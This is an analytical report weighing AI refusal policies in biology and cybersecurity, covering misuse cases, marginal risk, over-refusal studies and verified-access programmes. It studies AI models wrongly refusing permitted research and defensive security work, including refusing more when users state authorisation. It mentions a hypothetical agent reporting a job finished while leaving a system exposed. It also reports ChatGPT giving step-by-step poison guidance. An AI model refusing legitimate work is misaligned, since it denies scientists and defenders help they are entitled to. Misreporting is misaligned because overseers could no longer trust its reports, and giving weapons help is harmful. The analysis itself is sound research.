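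The ChatGPT cases involve a different kind of user. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons since the previous summer. According to OpenAI, most of the questions were about poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). The Decoder recounts that some people got step-by-step instructions that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals would hinder health researchers. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report them to the authorities, and the law did not require it to.

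These accounts show that people ask dangerous questions and that assistants have sometimes answered them. They cannot show how many attacks the restrictions prevented. Nobody knows how many of the hundreds of people who asked were planning harm, and how many were curious, writing a novel or testing the filter. It is also unknown what the people who got no answer did next. Companies see only the misuse they detect, and they choose which cases to publish, so a growing number of cases might mean more misuse or better detection.

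The lack of a known AI-assisted epidemic is also weak evidence that the restrictions work. If the risk without them were 1 per cent a year, there would be about a 90 per cent chance of a decade without an attack even if the restrictions did nothing. Cyberattacks are common enough that researchers could in principle compare their number before and after a restriction, but attackers' tools change so quickly that the comparison would be hard to interpret.

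### What would they use instead?

Marginal risk is the risk that an AI system adds beyond what other available sources already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to assess it. An analyst first specifies who would attack and how, then works out how large the risk is without the model and how well existing defences deal with it. Next, the analyst gives evidence that the model adds risk, assesses how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and doubts. When Kapoor and colleagues applied this scheme to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had skipped steps, often the comparison with what people could already do.

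The marginal-risk argument was written for the debate about open-weight models, but it applies equally to a refusal. AI companies used it to defend themselves in April 2026, after scientists released conversations in which chatbots had given them advice on biological weapons. SFist (2026), a San Francisco news site, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said the answers reflected public information and did not enable real harm. Experts quoted in the coverage partly agreed. An attacker would still need specialised knowledge, controlled materials and repeated practice, according to a summary of their view by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology.

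Restricting a model may still prevent misuse when the information is public. Novices in both of the larger biology studies had internet access, and those who also had AI did far better on the computer tasks. A model can find the relevant page, adapt it to the user's problem and explain what went wrong. A fair test compares the model with everything else that could do this work, which now includes other models.

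The most important of these are open-weight models, several of which refuse almost nothing. The objection to restrictions is that if a free model will answer, a refusal by Claude or ChatGPT inconveniences honest people and only sends dishonest people to the other model. The developer who sent blocked questions to a competitor's model switched in this way, although that model may not have been open-weight.

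In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 specialists to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4 per cent if countermeasures were also in place. Those countermeasures combined closed weights for leading models, safeguards that were harder to bypass, and checks by synthetic-DNA companies on their customers and orders. The drop therefore cannot be attributed to refusals alone, and the estimate excludes leading models with open weights, whose refusals are the easiest to avoid.

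The marginal-risk argument also has a weakness when every developer uses it. Each can truthfully say that its new model adds little to what other models already offer. But if ten developers in turn each release a slightly more helpful model on those grounds, the total increase may be large. One company's refusal has little effect alone, but it prevents later developers from citing that company's model to justify their own releases.

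### Buying time

The usual reply to the objection that people can switch to open-weight models is that those models are worse and arrive later. If a new closed model has a dangerous ability and its restrictions hold, most people must wait for an open model to match it. The Singapore Consensus estimates that this takes several months, which gives defenders time to prepare.

In 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies access to its most capable hacking model before making it widely available, and they used it to find and fix weaknesses in important systems. SecureBio credits this with giving defenders valuable time, but calls the success ad hoc because it depended on one company's choice. Giving defenders a head start suits software because a repair can be made within days and protects a system against every later model used to look for the same flaw.

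Delay is less useful in biology, where vaccines, protective equipment and laws on DNA orders can take years and no repair removes the weakness for good. A delay of a few months helps most if governments have already started on these defences. But even if nobody uses the time, attackers have the stronger model for fewer months. In Righetti's estimate, AI at his danger level adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. A six-month delay would therefore avoid about 6,000 deaths, or about 3,000 with his reviewers' figures, and a three-month delay would avoid half as many. These estimates assume that nobody gets around the restrictions, and no trial has yet shown uplift as large as he assumes.

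"Several months" is also an average over many abilities. An open model might trail by a year in one field and match the leaders in another, as four of them did on the laboratory question described earlier. Anthropic argues that rivals are shortening the gap by copying. It says several Chinese laboratories collected Claude's answers in bulk to train their own models, and warns that such copies gain the abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping this, but if it is right, how long a refusal delays misuse depends partly on how well the company protects even its answers to harmless questions from bulk collection.

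### An example with numbers

All the numbers below are invented except the value placed on a life. Suppose ten people a year make a serious attempt at a biological catastrophe and turn to AI for help. Suppose also that unrestricted help from the leading assistants raises each person's chance of success by 3 in 10,000, and that a success kills a million people. Without restrictions, AI would then add 0.003 catastrophes a year, or about one every 330 years.

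Now suppose that refusals stop half of these people from getting help from any leading assistant. Those people turn to an open-weight model, which gives them two-thirds of the help they would have had. The restrictions therefore prevent:

10 × 0.0003 × ½ × ⅓ = 0.0005 catastrophes a year

That is one catastrophe every 2,000 years, or 500 expected deaths a year. No company could learn from experience whether its policy was working.

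Suppose the assistants also wrongly refuse 100 million harmless requests a year, at an average cost of $10 each in lost time and worse work, for a total of $1 billion. Righetti equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion, or roughly $8.3 million each. At that rate, preventing the 500 deaths is worth $4.2 billion. On these assumptions, the restrictions do more good than harm, even though nearly everyone they affect is innocent and almost no refusal prevents harm.

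The conclusion is fragile. Each row of the table changes a single assumption and leaves the cost at $1 billion.

| Assumption | Expected deaths prevented per year | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 500 | $4.2 billion |
| Refusals stop nine attackers in ten, not half | 900 | $7.5 billion |
| AI adds 3 in 1,000 to the chance of success | 5,000 | $42 billion |
| One serious attempt a year, not ten | 50 | $0.4 billion |
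| The open-weight model gives 95 per cent of the help | 75 | $0.6 billion |
| The open-weight model gives all of the help | 0 | $0 |

If the number of attempts, the added chance of success and the death toll are all three times lower than assumed, the value falls to about $0.15 billion. If all are three times higher, it rises to about $112 billion. Reasonable people could choose numbers at either end, and none of the trials or misuse reports would prove them wrong.

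The cost is just as uncertain, because $10 is only an average and a rare refusal can matter far more. If refusals caused a six-month delay in a single treatment that saves 1,000 lives a year, 500 lives would be lost, which equals the entire benefit in the first row.

In the example, agreement among the companies could at most double the benefit, to 1,000 expected deaths prevented a year. Even if every leading closed assistant refused all ten attackers every time, the attackers would still have the open-weight model. Harmless users would lose the chance to ask a second company, so the $1 billion cost would rise too. If the open-weight model gave attackers one-third of the help instead of two-thirds, the benefit would also double, without the closed assistants blocking any more requests.

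## What do the restrictions cost scientists and security defenders?

The last example assumed that a wrongful refusal costs $10 on average. Nobody has measured the real figure. It depends mostly on how much the user relied on the assistant and how good the best alternative is.

### How much scientists rely on AI

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, and found that nearly half used AI every day. On average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, gives the sample as 637 researchers in the United States and Britain.

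These are the scientists' own estimates, in a study led by a company that sells AI. A global survey cited by Aiken et al. (2026) does show that use is growing, from 37 per cent of researchers in 2024 to 58 per cent in 2025. But only 22 per cent of the American respondents thought AI would improve the quality of their work, so heavy use doesn't prove that they would lose much without it.

Scientists use AI assistants mostly for work that doesn't resemble weapons research. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. But a safety classifier that reacts to subject matter can block a summary of a paper about a virus as easily as a plan for an experiment on one, so a virologist may lose help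 with routine work too.

The average scientist could lose at most about seven hours a week to refusals. Someone who lost all help from AI would lose all seven hours, while someone who could get five of them back by using another assistant would lose two. Most scientists lose no time, because their fields aren't restricted. This estimate leaves out work that a scientist could do only with AI, which may matter more than the lost hours.

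Scientists who lose time to these restrictions don't always make fewer discoveries, either. Codreanu and colleagues found that AI speeds up work at the computer, which makes physical experiments the bottleneck, and scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. A biologist with ten ideas waiting for laboratory time loses little when an assistant refuses to help with an eleventh. The loss is larger if the assistant would have shown that seven of the ten were hopeless, or if the biologist works entirely on a computer.

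Each refusal also deprives legitimate researchers of more help as models improve, because the ability that makes a model worth restricting is often the one they wanted to use.

### How a refusal does damage

Most obviously, scientists and security defenders lose time rewording requests or finding other tools. Unpredictable refusals make this worse because researchers can't plan around them as they could around a fixed rule. Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, whose laboratory comparison appears on bede.im, complain that Claude's sensitivity varies even within one release of a model. In a single week, Claude Opus refused test questions about the structure of DNA and "what is a *k*-mer?" (a short stretch of genetic sequence) yet freely discussed the genomes of viruses that cause disease.

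A refusal does more damage when an AI agent is doing a long job unattended. Suppose an analysis has 40 steps and each has a 1 per cent chance of a wrongful block. If the blocks are independent, the agent has only a 67 per cent chance of finishing, so about one job in three would be stopped. A person at the keyboard could reword the blocked step in a minute, but an agent running overnight may sit idle until morning unless somebody has given it a second model to use. Constantinides and Quick advise researchers in fields that Anthropic's classifier flags to find a backup model.

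A fallback keeps the job going but can distort the result without anyone noticing. For example, a researcher might use a leading model to sort 1,000 patient records. If the classifier flags the 80 that mention a dangerous infection, a weaker model sorts those. Any difference between the infected patients and the rest may then be partly due to the change of model. Anthropic's app labels fallback answers, but a researcher who runs the job through a script may never look at the labels.

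Even software made for scientists can switch models in this way. Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)* warns that a different Claude model may handle some sensitive life-science requests. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, concludes that even a correct result may be unsuitable for science if researchers can't inspect how the AI produced it. The interviews were about AI agents in general, not fallbacks, but a scientist who doesn't know which model did the analysis can't describe the method properly. Recording the model's name beside every answer would fix much of this with almost no effort.

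The hardest loss to see is research that never starts. Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring new directions often ask AI to propose what to investigate. A doctoral student whose assistant refuses at that stage might choose another subject, leaving no failed experiment or late paper to count. Nobody knows how many projects end this way. A few of them would have been dangerous, so sometimes this will be a good outcome.

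### Refusals during a cyberattack

The best evidence on security defenders comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026). It studied 2,390 requests that students made to three AI models at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live computer systems from professional hackers. All of the requests were legitimate, so every refusal was a mistake. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2 per cent, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.6 per cent.

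| Kind of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| With security words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
| User states that the work is authorised | 21.8% |
| User does not state this | 11.6% |
| System hardening (closing weaknesses before an attacker uses them) | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
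| Responding to an attack | 18.9% |
| Reading system logs | 0% |

Requests with security words were refused 2.72 times as often as requests without them. But these words can't explain most of the refusals. The published percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained one, and that those requests accounted for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals.

Campbell and colleagues found much the same using a different method. They trained simple programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. A program that used the meaning of the whole request scored 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program that checked only for security words or a claim of authorisation scored 0.57. The models seem to refuse requests that broadly resemble hacking, so a defender can't prevent refusals just by avoiding a few words.

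Models refused 21.8 per cent of the students' requests that included a statement of authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), nearly twice the rate for requests without one. This might be because students mentioned their authorisation mainly when the task looked suspicious. To check, Campbell and colleagues removed the statements and sent the same tasks again. The refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent, so the statements themselves apparently caused much of the difference. In biology, RefusalBench similarly found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more harmless requests when told that the user was a qualified researcher.

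Campbell and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: a justification may signal to the model that the request is sensitive, or the model may have learned that attackers often pretend to be security researchers. It is reasonable for a model to give an unverified claim little weight, but refusing more often because of the claim is harder to defend, since doing so teaches honest users to say less about what they are doing.

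The models refused half of the requests that contained both a security word and a claim of authorisation. That figure is striking but unreliable because, judging by the other percentages, only about ten requests fit the description.

Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching for typical phrases. They counted vague advice and suggestions to consult a professional as well as outright refusals, so the overall rate of 12.2 per cent includes some students who got partial help. The models they tested date from 2024, but the problem seems to persist in newer ones. In 2026, five closed models in CyberDualEval each refused more than a quarter of safe security requests.

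The consequences could be worse for autonomous agents. Campbell and colleagues describe an agent that detects an intrusion, analyses the malicious software and then hardens the system. If refusals were independent and occurred at the rates in the table, the agent would get through both the analysis and the hardening only 37 per cent of the time. It might also report the job as finished while leaving the system exposed. Such an agent would probably be told in its instructions that it is authorised to do security work, which could make refusals even more likely. Campbell and colleagues did not test agents, so these risks remain hypothetical.

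They also argue that refusals put defenders at a disadvantage, because attackers can pick an unrestricted model while a company's security staff must use the tools their employer has approved. This seems right for many ordinary defenders, such as a hospital with two people in its IT department, which has neither the freedom to experiment nor early access to the strongest models. It is less true where both sides want those models, because attackers run into the safeguards and Anthropic gave selected companies and agencies early access to its best hacking model.

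### What researchers report

In biology, most first-hand evidence is anecdotal. People whose questions were answered have little reason to write about it, so the anecdotes can show what kinds of harm the restrictions cause but not how often.

One example comes from a researcher who answered the Nigerian government's call for vaccines against Lassa fever, a viral disease that circulates in West Africa. The researcher asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for help using the genetic diversity of local strains to design a vaccine. ChatGPT and Claude limited their help because parts of the request looked sensitive. DeepSeek helped much more, which let the project continue, and the researcher now has vaccine components ready for laboratory tests. Nobody can say whether DeepSeek's help was any good until those tests are done. The limits set by two leading American assistants did not keep the information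 from someone willing to try a third.

In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the user csernab reports that ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex had become much less useful for computational biology over the previous few weeks, especially since the release of GPT-5.6. According to csernab, they often blocked normal tasks such as debugging code, searching for papers and summarising results. The post asks whether researchers will have to move to other tools.

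The comparison by Constantinides and Quick, in which only Claude Opus 5.5 refused, is also a single case, but it includes a grade for each answer. The question came from clinical metagenomics, which identifies the microbes in a patient by reading all the genetic material in a sample. Quick wanted to know why a common method of removing human DNA with a soap-like substance works best in very salty conditions.

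The two open-weight models that beat the older Opus 5 did so at their maximum effort setting, while Opus 5 ran one level lower. At that lower setting, the open-weight models scored between 60 and 75 per cent, and only Kimi K3 matched Opus 5. Effort settings may not be equivalent across companies, and a researcher can choose the highest one. DeepSeek's best answer took three and a half minutes and cost 5 cents, while Opus 5's answer cost $2.15.

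Judging the answers still took expertise. The models' facts were nearly always right, but several models repeated doubtful claims from the literature. One such claim, that the method misses a whole class of viruses, was supported by a citation to a study that had not tested for them. Quick spotted the mistake, but a newcomer to the field might have built an experiment on it.

### Who bears the cost

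The restrictions heavily affect people who study infectious disease, because they can hardly describe their work without naming a dangerous microbe. In RefusalBench, changing only the protein in a request often turned an answer into a refusal. A virologist might be blocked while a cancer researcher using the same software and statistics is not.

In such a field, a large institute can pay for several assistants, run an open-weight model on its own computers and have someone apply for vetted access. A small laboratory may have one subscription and a doctoral student who maintains the code. The institute might need ten minutes to get around a refusal that would take the student a week.

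Researchers outside the United States may have the fewest options. In csernab's experience, OpenAI's trusted access for biology seemed open only to Americans, or at least hard for individuals to get. People who replied on the forum posted the application form but didn't say which countries were eligible. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed only American and British scientists, so there is much less evidence about how much scientists rely on AI in places like Nigeria, where diseases such as Lassa fever do most of their harm.

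Foreign researchers can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their questions. This happened in June under the export controls on Claude Fable 5, which covered even some Anthropic employees. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that the episode worried politicians around the world and strengthened calls for "sovereign AI", which a country controls itself. A research agency abroad might now reasonably prefer a slightly weaker model that no foreign government can switch off.

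### What happens when researchers switch

Researchers who move to an open-weight or foreign model may get nearly equivalent answers to a question like Quick's, which mostly requires finding and combining published papers. The gap is probably larger for the hardest problems, where the leading closed models are still some months ahead. That lag matters little for routine analysis, but it may hurt a drug designer competing with laboratories that have vetted access to the best models.

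Switching models also takes work, because the researcher has to learn how the new model fails, repeat old checks and perhaps ask permission to send patient data to a new company. A hospital can avoid sending the data out by running an open-weight model on its own computers. But large models need expensive hardware, so many people will use them through a hosting service, as Constantinides and Quick did.

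The move also reduces safety, because Anthropic can monitor the use of its own models and ban accounts that misuse them, while a company that publishes a model can't do this for copies on other people's computers. A hosting service could monitor its customers, but it may lack both the experts and the incentive.

If refusals mainly drive legitimate biologists to an unrestricted model, the company that refused them has fewer examples of normal research to help it recognize false alarms. The researchers can also take every later question to that model, including the rare one where a warning would have been useful. Malicious users attract less suspicion among these researchers than they would on a service used mostly by people evading safeguards. These effects are inferred, and no published figures show how many researchers have switched because of refusals.

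### Measuring the effect on science

No study has yet measured how AI restrictions affect total scientific output. Codreanu and colleagues measured reliance on AI, and the refusal tests measured how often models decline. Multiplying these two measurements would not give the number of discoveries lost, because that would not account for what people do after a refusal.

AI companies could measure some of the restrictions' effects from their own records. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions, and a similar analysis could count how often a scientist rewords a refused request, gives up or comes back the next day. It would not show whether a scientist who gave up then got the answer from a rival's model.

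Another approach is to study sudden changes in access. Economists often compare people affected by a change with similar people who weren't, before and after it happened. The changes so far are poorly suited to this method. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June after only three days, so few researchers can have come to depend on it. Anthropic's relaxation of its biology rules in August did little for professional research.

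Staff at the US Department of Health and Human Services had more to lose. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* reports that the department cut off their access to Claude after President Trump declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". An employee of the department's Food and Drug Administration said the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". A researcher could compare how fast the affected offices worked before and after. But the staff lost Claude for every purpose, so the comparison would reveal little about the effects of refusals on a few topics.

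A randomised trial would be more convincing. A company that wants to give vetted laboratories a less restricted model, but can't admit them all at once, could draw lots for the first places. A year later, it could compare the work of the laboratories it admitted with the work of those still waiting. With 200 laboratories in each group, those waiting might publish 200 papers and those admitted 220. That would be a large effect, but a difference of 20 papers could easily arise by chance. To detect it reliably, the trial would need at least 1,600 laboratories in each group, and more if some laboratories publish far more than others. Quicker measures, such as the time to finish a standard analysis, would need fewer laboratories but provide weaker evidence about discoveries.

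Even a trial of that size would measure the harm from one company's restrictions while other assistants were still available. A laboratory in the restricted group could take its refused questions elsewhere, as Constantinides and Quick did, and its output might hardly suffer. If every leading company restricted the same topics, that laboratory would have only weaker models and would lose more than the trial had measured. Measuring the harm from a shared restriction would require several companies to lift theirs for the same randomly chosen laboratories at the same time.

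## Does verified access for professionals solve the problem?

Through their trusted access programmes, Anthropic and OpenAI consider who is asking as well as what they ask, so a limit meant for the general public need not apply to a vaccine laboratory. This helps established institutions a good deal but does much less for people without an institution. Companies that require similar evidence from applicants will tend to turn away the same people.

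### Why it helps to know who is asking

The company in the earlier example blocks a request if more than 1 in 1,000 of the people who send it mean harm. Suppose 1 in 200 of the people who ask a certain question about viruses is malicious, so the company refuses them all. It then introduces a check that 90 per cent of legitimate senders pass, along with 5 per cent of malicious ones. Only about 1 in 3,600 of those who pass is malicious, so the company can answer them and go on refusing everyone else.

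Verification doesn't make every request safe to answer. If 1 in 10 people sending a request is malicious, about 1 in 160 of those who pass verification still are, so the company should refuse verified users too.

Vetting looks worthwhile in the earlier example of biological attacks, where restrictions prevented deaths worth $4.2 billion a year and cost harmless users $1 billion. If vetting removes 60 per cent of that cost but also lets through 5 per cent of the attackers whom refusals would have stopped, the cost falls by $0.6 billion and the protection by about $0.2 billion. People who can't get vetted bear all of the remaining $0.4 billion cost.

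All of this depends on the 5 per cent figure, which is invented. Checking a person's ID and employer will stop most would-be poisoners with no link to science, but it is less effective against scientists who intend harm. The people in Anthropic's five biology cases were all working scientists, and some could probably have passed the check.

Lone attackers with good credentials seem to be very rare. At the rate Righetti guessed for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, a programme with 10,000 such members would have one would-be attacker about every 330 years, even if vetting screened out nobody. The guess does not cover state weapons programmes or stolen accounts, which the companies' terms seem largely designed to guard against.

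### What applicants have to show

On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access for security work, in place of a single level. Approved users get the company's strongest models with fewer blocks.

According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual can apply for Defense Access, the lowest level, with a paid plan, a government photo ID and a description of the work. Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and declares that it protects its accounts properly. From 15 December 2026, proper protection means using a login method that resists phishing and having no long-lived access keys.

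Red Team Access, for people who break into systems with permission, requires organisation-controlled devices and background checks on staff. Applicants also have to prove that they do this work professionally. An in-house team might show its members' certificates, its published research or a redacted test report. The US government takes part in the review for Specialized Access.

Some things stay off limits at every level, including extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The biology safeguards don't change either. Anthropic warns that permitted work may still set off false alarms. It normally keeps members' data to monitor for misuse, has people review automated warnings, and can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees violations.

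In biology, Anthropic started later. In August 2026, its *Expanding support for scientists* described an access programme that it was setting up with the US government and that had enrolled its first participants. The resulting Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field access to the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with what Anthropic calls more permissive safeguards for biology.

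OpenAI's broadest route to verified access is for organisations that want to use its ordinary models for biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply for the organisation, and to have a research purpose that fits its mission. Approved uses range from vaccine development to teaching under an institution's supervision. The organisation must confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct and a named person who watches for misuse by insiders. It must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and it covers OpenAI's costs if a member's breach of the terms leads to claims by outsiders.

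A separate scheme, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement. Members get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but OpenAI still blocks anything associated with weapons.

OpenAI also reserves GPT-Rosalind, its most capable life sciences model, for institutions. *Request access* sets similar conditions on governance and security, and the person who applies must show a government ID. OpenAI will sponsor access for groups building defences against epidemics. Its first partners include a company that screens DNA orders, and *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* invites qualified applicants from any country.

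| Programme | Can individuals apply? | What it opens | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Yes | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | No | Authorised break-ins, writing attack tools | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | No | Testing power grids, bank transfers and flight systems | None |
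| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | No | Approved biology on ordinary models | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | No | OpenAI's strongest life-science model | Not stated |

Neither Anthropic's description of its cyber programme nor OpenAI's application form for biology gives the number of applicants or approvals. The closest thing to a figure is Anthropic's remark that high demand is delaying Red Team reviews. Without a rejection rate, it is hard to tell whether a programme serves most of the professionals who need it or only a select few.

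### Matching the check to the risk

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, has published a more graduated approach. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose rules for specialised models trained on biological data, such as those that design proteins. They interviewed people who had run or considered access controls, and revised the draft after a workshop with experts.

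The framework sorts tools into four levels of risk. It also distinguishes between downloading a model and using it through a hosted interface, where the host can watch for odd patterns of use and keep the safeguards in place. Hosting generally lowers the required check by one step.

| Risk of the tool | Example | Who may download it | Who may use it when hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Predicts whether a protein will bind to another molecule | Anyone | Anyone |
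| Low | General model of proteins or genomes, not tested in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Redesigns a harmless gene-therapy virus to evade immunity | Those users, with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | Trained on dangerous microbes and checked against new experiments | Those users, with a specific project | Those users, with a reason |

A host might check a user's email address and affiliation to establish legitimacy. Before accepting the user's reason for access, it might hold a video call or look at an ID, then check publications, conference attendance or an ORCID record (a researcher's permanent identification number). Someone with none of these can still offer a reasonable explanation. Only downloading the riskiest tools calls for evidence of a particular project, such as a grant document or a colleague who can confirm the plans.

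Google DeepMind already divides access to AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures, in a similar way. Anyone can use a hosted version, but only people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the model. Carter and Butchello note that commercial concerns, as well as safety, often shape such arrangements.

ChatGPT and Claude are hosted too. Under the same rules, a biologist with a few publications and a sensible reason could qualify for sensitive help without an employer's signature. OpenAI requires considerably more, and it has some reason to, because a general assistant can help with many stages of a project and a protein model with only one. DNA manufacturers also go beyond the NTI checks for their riskiest orders, often asking for a biosafety officer's signed approval, though they ship physical material. But OpenAI's biology programme also covers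 ordinary computational work, where it is harder to see why a named insider-threat officer is necessary.

### Who gets left out

A discussion on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, includes accounts from scientists who can't apply for trusted access as an organisation. A virologist in Taiwan pays for a personal account because the university has no budget for an institutional one. OpenAI's safeguards blocked the virologist's question about whether cells become more acidic or less so during an enterovirus infection. An immunology student in the United States, with five years in the field, had already shown OpenAI an ID but couldn't apply as an individual, and reported being limited in half of their work. One contributor thinks that most life scientists who use AI are in this position, though the thread offers no evidence for that.

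These accounts suggest that the Taiwanese virologist's problem was the lack of an institutional account, whereas csernab had suspected a requirement for American citizenship. The two obstacles still overlap, since universities in poorer countries are less likely to buy such an account.

Small laboratories can apply, but the conditions suit them poorly. In a group of three, the person who monitors for insider threats is also one of the people who should be monitored. A physicist who wants to move into virology may have trouble showing that the work fits a physics institute's mission. Students and other newcomers face a similar difficulty because they need a record in a field before they can get full help with it.

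In cybersecurity, an individual with Defense Access can look for software flaws independently and collect the rewards companies offer for them, but can't get help writing attack tools, which is part of a professional tester's job. A small testing firm can apply for Red Team Access if it has a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. Otherwise it needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers. A skilled tester who started a solo business last month without such a credit would have to wait.

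The companies also have to judge applicants on factors that have little to do with skill. In an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the factors that can count against an organisation include the legal environment where it operates, the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. It is sensible to worry about access reaching the wrong people, but these criteria mean that a hospital's security team could be refused because of its government's behaviour, however well it documents its own work.

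One person Carter and Butchello consulted said that some scientists might not want to identify themselves for vetting, for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

### When every company asks for the same papers

Suppose 1,000 legitimate virologists want fuller access, and 300 of them have no institution that can apply for them. Two companies each reject all 300 and approve 90 per cent of the other 700, making their mistakes independently. Only about 7 of the 700 are rejected by both companies, compared with all 300 of those without an institution. Adding a third company with the same rule would reduce the 7 to about 1, but all 300 would still be rejected.

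This is joint refusal applied to people instead of requests, and it is harder to escape because getting a university affiliation is harder than rewording a question. The same researchers would be excluded every time, so the harm would build up over their careers. If the third company accepted publications instead of an institution's signature, it could admit many of the 300. Variety in the evidence that programmes accept therefore matters more than the number of programmes.

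Existing programmes vary somewhat. Anthropic, for example, vets individuals for defensive security work, while OpenAI's biology programme does not vet individuals. But Anthropic's programme covers security rather than biology, so it does not help the virologist in Taiwan.

### Ways to let more people in

The most direct remedy is to vet individuals in biology as well. The immunology student on the forum proposed a yearly check that could combine a background check, university transcripts or grant numbers, published papers and a questionnaire. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access suggests that checking individuals is practical. A company that vets individuals loses the supervision that a good institution provides, which a transcript can't replace. The company could limit the risk by giving individuals a middle level of access, enough for data analysis and routine virology, and reserving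 the most sensitive work for supervised laboratories.

Sponsorship would let an established scientist vouch for others. Anthropic does something similar when it offers Claude plans to academic and nonprofit laboratories. The head of a laboratory is verified once and then adds its researchers, but the offer did not lift Fable's restrictions for biologists and chemists. Extending the arrangement to restricted topics would help doctoral students and visiting researchers. It would not help people who have no professor to ask, and a cautious professor might decline to vouch for a stranger.

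Rejected applicants also need a way to correct mistakes. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, and applicants who qualify for a lower level of access get it while they wait for a decision on a higher one. These rules help, but Anthropic also decides the second application. A proper appeal would go to someone outside the company who could see the reasons for the rejection, and Anthropic's terms for the cyber programme mention no such person. OpenAI's biology terms let the company suspend access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary.

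Outside bodies already do part of the vetting in cybersecurity, where Anthropic accepts professional certificates and accreditations as evidence. Biology has fewer such credentials, but funders and research networks know their own scientists. Carter and Butchello suggest that these groups could run access platforms for their communities. They report that the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to such a platform for its own biological AI tools. They admit that the usual measures of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions, especially over newer and poorer ones in the Global South, and several of their interviewees wanted flexible criteria. One wanted a human to assess each applicant's evidence, but small developers often can't afford the staff time.

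A portable credential would go further, because a trusted body would vet a researcher once and every participating company would accept the result. At present, an approval for Anthropic's cyber programme doesn't even carry over between two organisations belonging to the same customer. Researchers keep the same ORCID identifier when they change jobs, but it doesn't certify that anyone has vetted them.

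A portable credential would save applicants a lot of paperwork and could free them from depending on one employer. But if a single body issued it and wrongly rejected 10 per cent of legitimate applicants, every company would shut those people out at once, along with anyone whose credential it wrongly revoked. If there were three issuers, each with the same error rate and making independent mistakes, only 1 legitimate applicant in 1,000 would fail with all three. A malicious applicant would also get three attempts, though, so each issuer would have to be stricter than a single issuer would. The mistakes would be independent only if the issuers checked different evidence, for example if one checked employment, another publications and a third references from colleagues.

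## What happens to students and to the spread of expertise?

Vetted access is for people with a career to document, which students don't yet have. Many students now learn partly by asking AI assistants, and if assistants refuse too many of their questions, fewer may become virologists or security testers. The risk depends on how much students rely on a few assistants and what they do when one refuses.

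### How many people depend on a few assistants?

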